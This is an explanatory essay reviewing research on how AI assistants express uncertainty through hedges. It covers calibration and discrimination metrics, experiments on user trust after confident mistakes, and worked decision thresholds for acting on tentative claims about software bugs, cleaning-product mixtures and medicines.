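Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Users accept 90% of plain answers and 50% of hedged ones, whether or not the answer is right. The table shows how many answers users accept, depending on which answers the assistant hedges.

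| Answers with a hedge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 72 |
| The 20 wrong ones | 10 | 72 |
| 4 wrong and 16 right | 16.4 | 65.6 |
| All 100 | 10 | 40 |

Hedging exactly the wrong answers prevents eight mistakes without losing any right answers. The third row has the same number of hedges, but they are spread across right and wrong answers in proportion to how many there are of each. Users then accept 4 × 0.5 + 16 × 0.9 = 16.4 wrong answers and 16 × 0.5 + 64 × 0.9 = 65.6 right ones. They avoid 1.6 mistakes but lose 6.4 right answers.

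Each hedge in this example lowers the chance that people accept an answer by 40 percentage points, so they accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, hedging does more good than harm only when more than half of the hedged answers are wrong. If accepting a wrong answer is k times as bad, the share of hedged answers that are wrong must exceed 1 / (1 + k), which is one in ten when k is 9.

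The example depends on two assumptions that may be false: that people discount hedged answers equally whether the answers are right or wrong, and that a hedge on one answer doesn't affect how people treat the others. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges may have made people warier of the unhedged answers too.

### Calibration error

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups, called bins, by how confident the model was. In each bin, they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and then average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

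ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the total number of answers and nₘ is the number in bin m.

Suppose a coding assistant diagnoses 100 bugs. It gives 50 diagnoses with 90% confidence, and 40 of them (80%) are right. It gives the other 50 with 60% confidence, and 20 of them (40%) are right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 10 points in the first group and 20 points in the second. Each group contains half the diagnoses, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. A perfectly calibrated assistant would score zero.

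The ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and errors within a bin can cancel out. If half the answers in a bin have 60% confidence and are all right, while the other half have 80% confidence and are right 40% of the time, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 70%. The bin therefore adds nothing to the ECE, although users who relied on the confidence figures would favour the less accurate answers.

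Studies therefore also report discrimination, usually as AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them completely. The assistant that diagnosed 100 bugs would score about 0.71.

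### Do hedging words track correctness?

Chat models of 2023 rarely hedged unless a user asked them to. Zhou and colleagues gave nine of them multiple-choice questions with four options. The models expressed doubt or confidence in only about 5% of their answers when they weren't asked to, and in about 65% when they were. Answers that expressed confidence were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for those that expressed doubt. The hedges carried some information, but someone who trusted the confident answers would have been wrong almost half the time.

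*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) studies newer models. To turn hedges into numbers, the researchers first had crowdworkers rate 10,000 model-written sentences from 0 to 100 for the confidence they expressed, then trained a small program to predict the ratings. Its predictions were typically about 7 points from people's average rating. But the researchers had discarded ratings far from the average for each level of confidence, so readers probably differ more than the 7-point figure suggests. They acknowledge that people could reasonably read "I believe the answer is apple" as either 30% or 70%.

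The researchers then tested models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. They gave the models either the question alone or the question with an instruction to hedge when uncertain.

| Model | ECE, question only | ECE, told to hedge | AUROC, question only | AUROC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
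| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

For most of these models, the wording of an ordinary answer gave readers little or no help in spotting mistakes. The instruction to hedge made the wording more helpful for most of them, and much more helpful for Claude Sonnet 4, but it made almost no difference for GPT-5. GPT-5 could still give a useful signal when asked for a numerical confidence score, with an AUROC of 0.72. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern, with an AUROC of 0.49 for its numbers and 0.82 for its wording.

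Refusals to answer are treated as zero confidence in the AUROC figures and left out of the ECE figures. A model can therefore get a high AUROC by declining questions it would get wrong, even if it hedges badly when it does answer. This may partly explain GPT-5 mini's high AUROC without instructions, which fell to 0.54 and 0.57 on two other sets of questions. Models also look worse calibrated on SimpleQA than they would on easier questions, because their plain answers sound confident but are mostly wrong. GPT-5 mini got only about 20% of SimpleQA questions right. Its ECE without instructions was 0.48 on SimpleQA but 0.25 on NQ-Open, where it got nearly 60% right.

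Few users ask a model to hedge, so Tao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to hedge without being asked. They had it answer each training question ten times, measured how closely the answers agreed in meaning, and trained it on sentences that expressed a matching level of confidence. On NQ-Open questions with no instruction to hedge, its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, the source of the training questions, its AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, and its ECE hardly changed, from 0.78 to 0.76. The benefit of such training may therefore depend on the kind of question.

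Models seldom hedge, perhaps partly because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model on short openings to an answer. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of confidence 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. The bias against doubt was much smaller in the human choices used to train such reward models, where expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. The study tested only one, early reward model, so it can't show how companies train their models now.

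### Do hedges reflect the model's own confidence?

When a model is confident but wrong, an unhedged answer misleads the reader but accurately reflects the model's confidence. To separate wrong answers from hedges that misrepresent confidence, Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared hedges with the consistency of a model's answers. They asked each question again several times and measured confidence as the share of new answers that didn't contradict the original. For example, if a coding assistant's original answer is that a bug is in module X, and nine of ten new answers are compatible with that, its confidence is 90%.

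For each hedge, they averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which a model used it. The average for "I think" shows how confident that model typically is when it uses the phrase, which may differ from what people mean by it. A model that says "perhaps" when it is nearly sure would confuse a new user, but if it did so consistently, a regular user could learn its habits, much as listeners in the gumball experiments learned a speaker's use of "might".

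Researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions and found that the hedges were fairly consistent within a set. When they used some of a set's questions to estimate a hedge's value on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error on the rest was 0.08 to 0.16. When they applied the estimate to a different set, the average error was 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a user who had learned what its hedges meant in one subject could misread them in another.

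The answers behind a model's most and least confident hedges also differed little in consistency. For most models, the hedges ranked in a similar order across question sets, but the ranking included answers with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the average rank correlation (1 would mean an identical order) fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, much of the ranking's apparent stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. The correlation for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, stayed at almost 0.8.

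If coding assistants behave similarly, the programmer can learn something from whether a diagnosis is hedged, but "probably" may not be a much stronger signal than "might". However, the models in the study were instructed to hedge when uncertain, so the results don't show how they hedge unprompted. Consistent answers are also an imperfect sign of confidence, since a model can repeat the same guess ten times.

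Some hedging may have little to do with evidence. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative essays written by models with 150 written by people. The model-written essays contained twice as much "performed hesitancy", Bakhshi's term for phrases that sound uncertain without pointing to any evidence or limit. But the models were prompted to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human essays were published pieces with no such instructions. This difference could explain some of the extra hesitancy.

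### What readers infer from an answer without hedges

A missing hedge can mislead people as much as a misplaced one, because they tend to read a plain statement as a confident one. In their first experiment with users, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about the capitals of little-known countries and the opening words of a reply from an AI called Marvin. Participants chose whether to use Marvin's answer or look it up later. They relied on nearly 90% of the openings that expressed confidence and nearly 90% of plain ones such as "The answer is". When an opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

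These figures are much more extreme than those from the medical experiment, where people still accepted about half of the hedged wrong answers. Zhou's participants couldn't see the answer and probably didn't know the capital, so they had almost nothing but the wording to go on. The experiment shows how people interpret the wording, but it probably overstates how closely they follow it when they have other information.

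Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how far readers' confidence in an answer differs from the model's. For multiple-choice questions, they took the model's confidence to be the probability it gave its chosen option compared with the others. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". The 301 participants saw only the question and the model's explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

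Readers overestimated the accuracy of the models' usual explanations. They were also worse than the models' internal probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the models had useful information that their explanations didn't convey. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations in three lengths, each starting with a statement of low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers gave better calibrated estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that readers can use informative hedges. It doesn't show that chatbots supply them, because the researchers chose the wording to fit probabilities that most chatbots don't display.

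The questions were also hard for people without specialist knowledge, so participants knew little that they could check the explanation against. A programmer who has tested module X can much more easily ignore a confident tone.

### Trust after confident mistakes

Hedges in the wrong places may also change how people treat later answers. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 50 rounds of the same game about capitals, in which participants learned after each round whether Marvin had been right. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for looking it up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. There were three groups of 25 people:

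- In the calibrated group, Marvin expressed confidence only when it was right and doubt only when it was wrong.
- In the overconfident group, it gave five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds and was calibrated otherwise.
- In the underconfident group, it expressed doubt about five right answers during the first 20 rounds and was calibrated otherwise.

The calibrated group chose correctly in 97% of rounds. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of confident answers and about 1% of doubtful ones. The overconfident group chose correctly in 76% of the miscalibrated rounds and 86% of the calibrated ones, so a few confident mistakes still affected people after the mistakes had stopped. The underconfident group chose correctly in 66% of rounds at first, but in 98% once Marvin was calibrated.

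The confident mistakes also changed how people treated doubt. In the overconfident group, every hedged answer was wrong, yet people relied on 9% of them, compared with 3% in the control setting. They seem to have concluded that Marvin's wording wasn't a reliable guide, whether it sounded confident or doubtful. The exact percentages are uncertain because the groups were small and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove people who weren't taking the task seriously.

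An earlier experiment found a similar difference with numbers instead of words. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people saw a simulated AI's confidence as a percentage, then bet up to 10 cents on whether its answer was right. The questions had fictional premises, because participants in a trial with real questions had looked up the answers to win more money. Each person saw 60 questions. For some, the AI's confidence was miscalibrated on questions 11 to 15, where it was either wrong with 70–100% confidence or right with 10–40% confidence.

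People who saw the five confident mistakes bet 5 cents on average and bet correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw only calibrated answers. Both differences were significant. The five underconfident answers lowered bets less, but they still reduced earnings. After the miscalibrated questions, people who had seen underconfident answers earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for those who had seen confident mistakes and 5.2 for those who had seen only calibrated answers.

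Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident mistakes. The table shows the results after question 40, which came at least 20 questions after the last mistake, and total earnings from question 19 onwards.

| Confident mistakes | Average bet after question 40 | Correct bets after question 40 | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 188 cents |
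| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 193 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 158 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 147 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 118 cents |

Seeing a single confident mistake didn't significantly reduce people's bets, but seeing three or more did. After seeing five, people could eventually use the confidence figures again to judge answers almost as well as those who had seen none, but they still bet less.

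Their caution may have been rational. After the AI made several confident mistakes, it was well calibrated in both experiments, but participants couldn't have known it would be. A real assistant might keep making confident mistakes, and a wary user would then do better. Still, the results suggest that a developer who improves a model's hedges shouldn't expect existing users to benefit immediately. Participants in both experiments also found out after every question whether the AI had been right, whereas chatbot users often don't find out.

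### Accurately placed hedges in a puzzle task

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models hedge in the right places. It uses recordings of a puzzle in which a person, the Helper, can see a target pattern of four pieces, and an AI, the Worker, can see the 24 pieces available. The Helper describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and the Worker chooses one and places it. Several pieces look alike, and the Helper can't see the Worker's board, so the Worker can make a mistake without the Helper noticing.

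The 210 participants read recorded exchanges up to one of the Worker's messages. They took the Helper's point of view, rated how likely the Worker's placement was to be right, and said what they would do next, such as continue, ask the Worker to undo the placement or ask it to explain. The Worker had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time.

Each of the five groups had about 42 people. The first group read the Worker's original messages, which often just repeated the Helper's description. The second read the same messages with a precise description of the piece the Worker had placed. The third and fourth read those descriptions too, but the researchers added hedges to some messages. In the third group, they hedged about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. In the fourth, they added hedges where the model's uncertainty was high. The fifth group read the original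 messages but could see the board.

| What participants saw | Wrong placements accepted | Right placements accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 78.3% | 79.0% | 0.7 points |
| Precise descriptions | 57.1% | 78.6% | 21.5 points |
| Descriptions and accurately placed hedges | 36.4% | 73.7% | 37.3 points |
| Descriptions and hedges from the model's uncertainty | 50.2% | 60.1% | 10.0 points |
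| Original messages and the board | 30.1% | 64.8% | 34.8 points |

People who read the original messages accepted wrong placements as often as right ones. Accurately placed hedges, together with descriptions, more than halved the acceptance of wrong placements, but about half of that drop came from the descriptions alone. People knew which piece the Helper wanted, so if the Worker precisely described a different one, such as a piece with horizontal lines, they could see that it had misunderstood.

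Compared with descriptions alone, accurately placed hedges lowered acceptance of wrong placements by a further 20.7 points, which was only just significant (p = 0.049). They also widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong placements by 15.9 points, which was significant after correcting for the comparisons on that measure but not after correcting for all the measures together. People also rated how likely each placement was to be right, and these ratings didn't separate right from wrong placements significantly better with hedges than with descriptions alone. The evidence that hedges help beyond descriptions alone is weaker than the headline fall from 78% to 36% suggests.

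The evidence for an effect is stronger for the messages that had hedges. People accepted 34% of the wrong placements in those messages, compared with 59% of the same placements in the group with descriptions alone (p = 0.014).

### Why the model's own uncertainty didn't help

For the group with model-placed hedges, Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 in a separate request to divide its belief among the 24 pieces. They measured how widely the model spread its belief with a quantity called entropy:

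H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to piece i. Entropy is zero if the model gives one piece all the probability, and about 3.2 if all 24 pieces are equally likely. The researchers added a hedge whenever entropy was above 1.34, slightly less than the entropy of four equally likely pieces.

These hedges made the Worker sound about as unsure as the accurately placed ones did, but they didn't help people make better decisions. Compared with descriptions alone, they lowered acceptance of wrong placements by about 7 points and of right placements by about 18. Neither difference was significant, so the study doesn't establish that the hedges did harm. But they were significantly worse than accurately placed hedges at helping people tell right placements from wrong ones.

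A rough calculation, assuming these rates are accurate, gives the results for 100 placements, 36 right and 64 wrong. People who saw only descriptions would accept about 37 wrong placements and 28 right ones. The model's hedges would reduce those numbers to about 32 and 22, so people would avoid four or five mistakes but lose six or seven right placements. With accurately placed hedges, they would avoid about 13 mistakes and lose fewer than two right placements.

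The model's hedges were barely better than random. About 69% of them were on wrong placements, but about 64% of all placements were wrong. In this study, the model's stated belief in the piece it had chosen separated right placements from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). The failure is therefore evidence against hedges based on this weak signal, but not against hedges based on a better one.

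People's reactions may have made the problem of poorly placed hedges worse. Hedges coincided with a fall in acceptance from 87% to 49% for right placements and from 57% to 41% for wrong ones. The fall for wrong placements wasn't significant, and the researchers didn't test the fall for right ones separately. People also accepted 62% of the unhedged wrong placements, compared with 56% when they saw only descriptions. The lack of a hedge may have reassured them, although this difference could easily be due to chance. In the group with accurately placed hedges, acceptance of unhedged wrong placements instead fell from 51% to 37%.

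Newer models gave a somewhat better signal. The researchers tested a rule under which a model hedges whenever its uncertainty is above its median. With images of the puzzle, GPT-5.5 would have hedged 68% of its wrong placements and 41% of its right ones. Suppose the assistant in the opening example, which is right 80 times in 100, hedged at those rates. It would hedge about 14 wrong answers and 33 right ones, and users would accept about 12.6 wrong answers and 58.9 right ones. Compared with no hedges, they would avoid about five mistakes but lose 13 right answers. For an assistant that is usually right, a signal of this quality helps only if accepting a wrong answer is considerably worse than missing a right one.

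The models' uncertainty also hardly rose when the researchers added pieces that looked like the target, even though the models then made many more mistakes. It rose clearly when the Helper's instruction was vaguer. With similar pieces present, a model often moved most of its belief from the right piece to a wrong one instead of dividing it among them. A coding assistant might similarly blame the wrong one of two nearly identical modules without expressing more doubt, though the researchers didn't test this.

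A model can also ask a question when it is uncertain. When given images of the puzzle, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 after 6.2% and GPT-5 after 16.7%. GPT-5 asked significantly more often where the original Worker had made a mistake (22.3%) than elsewhere (11.1%). When given written descriptions of the pieces, it asked more often overall, but not significantly more often where the Worker had made mistakes. One advantage of asking over hedging is that the Helper knows which piece she wants and can say so.

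### From puzzles to other advice

The puzzle is unlike most situations in which people ask a language model for advice. The Worker was unsure which piece the Helper meant, and the Helper already knew. A patient who asks whether a dose is safe usually can't compare the answer with something she knows to be true, so a precise description may help her much less. The programmer is in between, because she can learn about module X from her test but not where the bug is.

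Participants also judged someone else's conversation, so accepting a wrong placement had no consequences for them. The Worker was wrong far more often than most people would tolerate in an assistant, which gave hedges more chances to prevent mistakes and fewer to cast doubt on right answers. To put hedges in the right places, the researchers also had to know which placements were wrong, and a deployed model can't know that for certain.

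Finally, both groups that saw hedges also saw precise descriptions, so the accurately placed hedges may have worked partly because they prompted people to compare the description with the piece they wanted. The same hedge might only lower the confidence of a user who has nothing to compare an answer with.

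## When is a tentative claim about a bug or a danger worth acting on?

Even if a model hedges in the right places, the user has to decide whether to act on its answer. That depends on how likely the claim is to be true, how much time, effort or money acting would take, and how much she could lose by not acting.

### The threshold for checking

Let p be the probability that the embedded claim is true, C the cost of checking it, and L the loss that a check would prevent if the claim is true. The user pays C every time she checks, and each check prevents an average loss of p × L. Checking is therefore worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or:

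p > C / L

Suppose the programmer needs ten minutes to inspect module X and would save two hours if the bug is there. Inspecting is worthwhile if the probability of finding the bug there is above 10 / 120, or about 8%. If the trace makes it 40% likely that the bug is in module X, an inspection saves her 0.4 × 120 − 10 = 38 minutes on average. After a clean result from the weaker test, the probability is only about 3%, so the inspection would take ten minutes and save less than four on average.

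The probability in this rule should reflect everything the programmer knows, not just the assistant's wording. But if she has no other information, she may not need to know exactly what the assistant meant by "might". People interpret "possible" as anything from 17% to 89%, all above 8%. Two programmers who interpret the word differently could still agree that module X is worth ten minutes, as long as they think the assistant's suggestions are a reasonable guide.

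The threshold is higher for easier bugs. In *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) observed 12 professional developers working on 17 debugging tasks in their own code. One task, in which parts of a program were stuck waiting for each other, took almost two and a half hours, but several took less than half an hour. If inspecting module X would save only 25 minutes, the threshold is 40%, and a bare "might" may not justify the effort. The threshold also rises if an inspection can miss the bug. If a programmer would spot the two-hour bug only half the time, the threshold is about 17%.

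When the bug could be in several modules, the programmer also has to decide where to look first. If her inspections are equally reliable, she should start with the module that has the highest probability of containing the bug per minute of inspection. Suppose module X has a 40% chance of containing the bug and takes an hour to inspect, while module Y has a 20% chance and takes ten minutes. If she stops as soon as she finds the bug, starting with X takes 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 66 minutes on average, and starting with Y takes 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 58 minutes. An assistant that mentions only module X doesn't give her the information for this comparison.

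The threshold is much lower when a mistake could cause an injury. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about combining two cleaning products, and it replies, "That mixture might release toxic gas." He could use just one of the products and scrub for ten more minutes. If he considers an injury from the gas as bad as losing 1,000 hours (60,000 minutes), his threshold for avoiding the mixture is 10 / 60,000, or one in 6,000. That is 500 times lower than the threshold for module X. The figure of 1,000 hours is arbitrary, but a higher figure would lower the threshold further. He should avoid the mixture on almost any interpretation of "might".

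Acting on a tentative warning can itself be harmful. If a patient reads in a chatbot's answer that her heart medicine might damage her liver and stops taking it, she may put her heart at risk. Stopping could therefore do more harm than she should expect from continuing. Asking a pharmacist has much less downside, so it is worthwhile at a much lower probability of liver damage than would justify stopping.

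### "Might be dangerous" and "might be safe"

A warning and a reassurance can express equal confidence but justify different actions. The table shows what the person with the cleaning products should do if the chatbot gives a number and he accepts it.

| Chatbot's confidence | "The mixture is dangerous" | "The mixture is safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% chance of danger: avoid it | 40% chance of danger: avoid it |
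| 95% | 95% chance of danger: avoid it | 5% chance of danger: avoid it |
| 99.99% | 99.99% chance of danger: avoid it | 0.01% chance of danger: use it |

He can act on the warning at all three levels, but on the reassurance only at the highest. To use the mixture, he would have to be more than 99.98% sure it is safe, and no ordinary hedge expresses that much confidence.

"This might be safe" and "this might be dangerous" can both be true at once, and neither rules out danger. Similarly, a patient who reads "I'm not sure, but this dose seems safe" learns that the model thinks the dose is probably safe, but not that she can take it without checking with a pharmacist.

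In practice, the person with the cleaning products can also read the labels. Suppose this takes one minute and settles the question. If p is the chance of danger, the average cost of each option in minutes is:

- 60,000p if he uses the mixture without checking
- 10 if he avoids it without checking
- 1 + 10p if he reads the labels and avoids the mixture only if it is dangerous

Reading the labels is the best option whenever the probability that the mixture is dangerous is between about one in 60,000 and 90%. He should therefore avoid the mixture if the chatbot is 95% confident that it is dangerous, but read the labels before using it if the chatbot is 95% confident that it is safe.

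People may also read a hedge as advice. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that probability words convey implicit recommendations more clearly than probabilities, while numbers convey probabilities more clearly than recommendations. "That mixture might release toxic gas" would therefore work well as a warning not to use it. "There is a 1% chance of toxic gas" is more informative, but someone who thinks 1% sounds small might use the mixture anyway, even though 1% is 60 times his threshold.

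Two phrases for the same low probability can have different effects. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change recommends describing improbable outcomes with negative terms such as "unlikely" rather than positive ones such as "a small probability". But in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report eight experiments with 4,150 people in which the negative terms made participants think there was less scientific consensus. If this applies to chatbots, "It's unlikely that the mixture will release toxic gas" could seem less well supported than "There is a small probability that it will". The second wording also draws attention to the danger, which matters when even a small probability justifies avoiding it.

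### What programmers do with uncertain suggestions

The developers whom Li and Coblenz observed often started debugging with theories too vague to test, then refined them as they gathered evidence, learning just enough about the code to fix the bug. One developer stepped through a program to a function that seemed relevant, couldn't follow it, and asked AI to explain it. A model's claim that "the bug might be in module X" resembles the vague theories these developers formed themselves, so they might treat it as a place to start looking. This is an inference, because the study didn't examine reactions to hedges and left out sessions in which AI did most of the debugging.

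AI assistance also seems to give programmers more to check. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 76 developers doing a programming task with or without AI, then had them label what they were doing at each point. Developers with AI focused more on creating code and on evaluating and verifying the results. But the researchers put people who rarely or never used AI for programming in the group without it, so some of the difference may come from the people rather than the tools.

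The most direct evidence about uncertainty comes from an experiment with code that OpenAI's Codex model wrote in 2022. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers at a large US technology company three short Python tasks, each with a flawed solution from the model. The programmers had ten minutes to correct each solution and could run unit tests (small checks of whether code produces the right output) at any time.

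Each programmer saw three solutions, one of them without highlighting. In another, the researchers highlighted tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces, to which Codex had given a low probability. In the remaining one, they highlighted tokens that programmers were likely to change. To find these, they had asked six programmers to correct the same solution, and they highlighted whatever at least four of the six had edited.

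| | No highlighting | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens changed or removed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Other tokens changed or removed | 21% | 19% | 13% |

Programmers finished significantly faster when highlights marked code likely to need editing than when they marked low-probability tokens. They were also faster than with no highlighting, but that difference was only marginally significant. The number of unit tests passed didn't differ significantly. Highlighting low-probability tokens had no clear benefit.

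As with the highlighted medical answers, a low probability can just mean that the model had several good options, such as different names for a variable. In one task, the low-probability highlights marked correct words such as "class" and "return", but not the unwanted "0" that made every answer wrong.

The programmers changed about two-thirds of the highlighted likely edits, but only about a quarter of the highlighted low-probability tokens. This suggests that they judged the highlighted code for themselves, much as people in the puzzle experiment could compare a hedged message with the piece they wanted. The experiment is also close to a best case for highlighting, because other programmers had already corrected the same code, and a tool that helps with new code can't use that information.

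The programmers preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they thought could be distracting, and asked for explanations of why code was uncertain. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) tested how much explanation helps. They showed 34 participants real proposed changes to a Python program, with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject each one. Some recommendations came alone, some with review comments, and some with both review comments and notes on the relevant lines of code.

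Participants trusted the system most when it gave the fullest explanations (an average of 3.99 out of 5), but they agreed with it most often, 89% of the time, when it gave only the review comments. Trust and agreement were both lowest for recommendations without reasons. Gao and colleagues suggest that fuller explanations led developers to question the AI more, which could be useful if they rejected more of its mistakes. We can't tell from agreement rates alone whether they did. The study also varied explanations rather than hedges.

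### Which lines are worth reading?

A programmer could apply the threshold to individual lines of code if she knew how likely each was to be wrong. Gros and Devanbu (2025) developed ways to estimate this in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*. They had models write code for programming problems, then looked for the smallest changes that would make the failed programs pass their tests. They then tested how well various methods predicted which lines and tokens would need to change.

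They measured the predictions with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened:

B = (1 / N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability that line i needs changing, oᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and N is the number of lines. Lower scores are better. If a share b of all lines need changing, a system that predicts b for every line scores b × (1 − b). The Brier skill score shows how much better a system does than that:

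skill = 1 − B / (b × (1 − b))

A perfect system has a skill score of 1, and one that gives every line the average probability scores 0. Gros and Devanbu's best methods, which used a small model to examine code from much larger ones, scored about 0.2 for lines.

An invented example shows how useful a score of 0.2 could be. Suppose 10 lines in a 100-line program are wrong, reading a line takes one minute, and catching a mistake saves 20 minutes. A line is then worth reading if the chance that it is wrong is above 1 / 20, or 5%. If the programmer knows only that 10% of lines are wrong, every line is above that threshold, so she should read all 100.

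Now suppose a calibrated system gives 25 lines a 34% chance of being wrong and the other 75 lines a 2% chance. Its skill score is about 0.21. She should read only the 25 lines, which contain 8.5 of the ten mistakes on average. She saves 75 minutes of reading but loses 30 minutes to the 1.5 mistakes she misses. Even with this modest score, she would save 45 minutes overall if she recognises every mistake she reads. Other patterns of predictions with the same score could be less useful, and Gros and Devanbu didn't test whether programmers benefit from their estimates.

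### What a cheap test changes

A programmer can often test a claim instead of working out how much to trust it. Suppose an assistant says a bug might be in module X, and a 20-second test would save her two hours if the bug is there. The test is worth running if the chance of finding the bug is above about 0.3%, so almost any reason to suspect module X is enough, and the assistant's claim only has to give her an idea of what to test.

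Once she has the test result, the assistant's confidence matters much less. A conclusive test settles whether the bug is in module X. Even with the weaker test, a clean result lowers a starting probability of 40% to about 3%, and one of 10% to about 0.6%, both below the 8% threshold for inspecting the module.

This makes vague hedges less of a problem in programming than in many other subjects. It also suggests a better reply, such as "The bug might be in module X; replace it with a stand-in and see whether the crash persists." The programmer in the opening example had already run that test, so she could have dismissed the suggestion immediately.

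Test results can also point to a bug before anyone has a theory about it. Fault-localisation tools rank parts of a program by how suspicious they are, and Gros and Devanbu note that traditional ones depend on failing tests. A common approach compares the code run by failing tests with the code run by passing ones. If a programmer has no failing test, an assistant's tentative claim may be her best lead, but she also has less to check it against.

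A test checks only the cases that the programmer thought to include. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment, deleting the unwanted "0" made the code pass every unit test provided, but it still failed in one unusual case that the tests didn't cover. Security flaws are harder to notice, because an insecure program can do everything its user expects. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study by Perry and others in which programmers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code and more confident in it. Passing a test is therefore much better evidence that code works than that it is safe.

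Testing a claim about a physical danger may cause the harm. Instead of mixing two cleaning products to see whether they release toxic gas, a user can read the labels, which provide independent information without the risk. A pharmacist can do the same for a medicine. A chatbot can help by naming what to look for. "Don't mix bleach with acidic cleaners, because they release chlorine gas" is more useful than "That mixture might be dangerous", because the user can check the labels for bleach and acids.

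### Do severe outcomes make a hedge sound more probable?

Under the threshold rule, severity affects the size of the loss but not the probability. But when people read a word such as "possible", they tend to infer a higher probability if the outcome is worse. Ulmer and colleagues cite several studies that found this even when the outcomes were equally common.

Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, suggest the cause is politeness. Doctors sometimes soften bad news, so a patient told she will "possibly" go deaf may think the doctor is more certain than he admits. The researchers asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor telling them they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and also that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100%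 matched what the doctor thought.

On average, the ratings peaked at 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness. Participants also said whether the doctor used "possibly" because he was unsure or because he wanted to be tactful. Tact was chosen by 60% for deafness, compared with 17% for insomnia. The table shows how their answers related to the probabilities.

| Why the doctor said "possibly" | Peak for insomnia | Peak for deafness |
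|---|---|---|
| He was unsure | 57% | 55% |
| He was being tactful | 71% | 74% |

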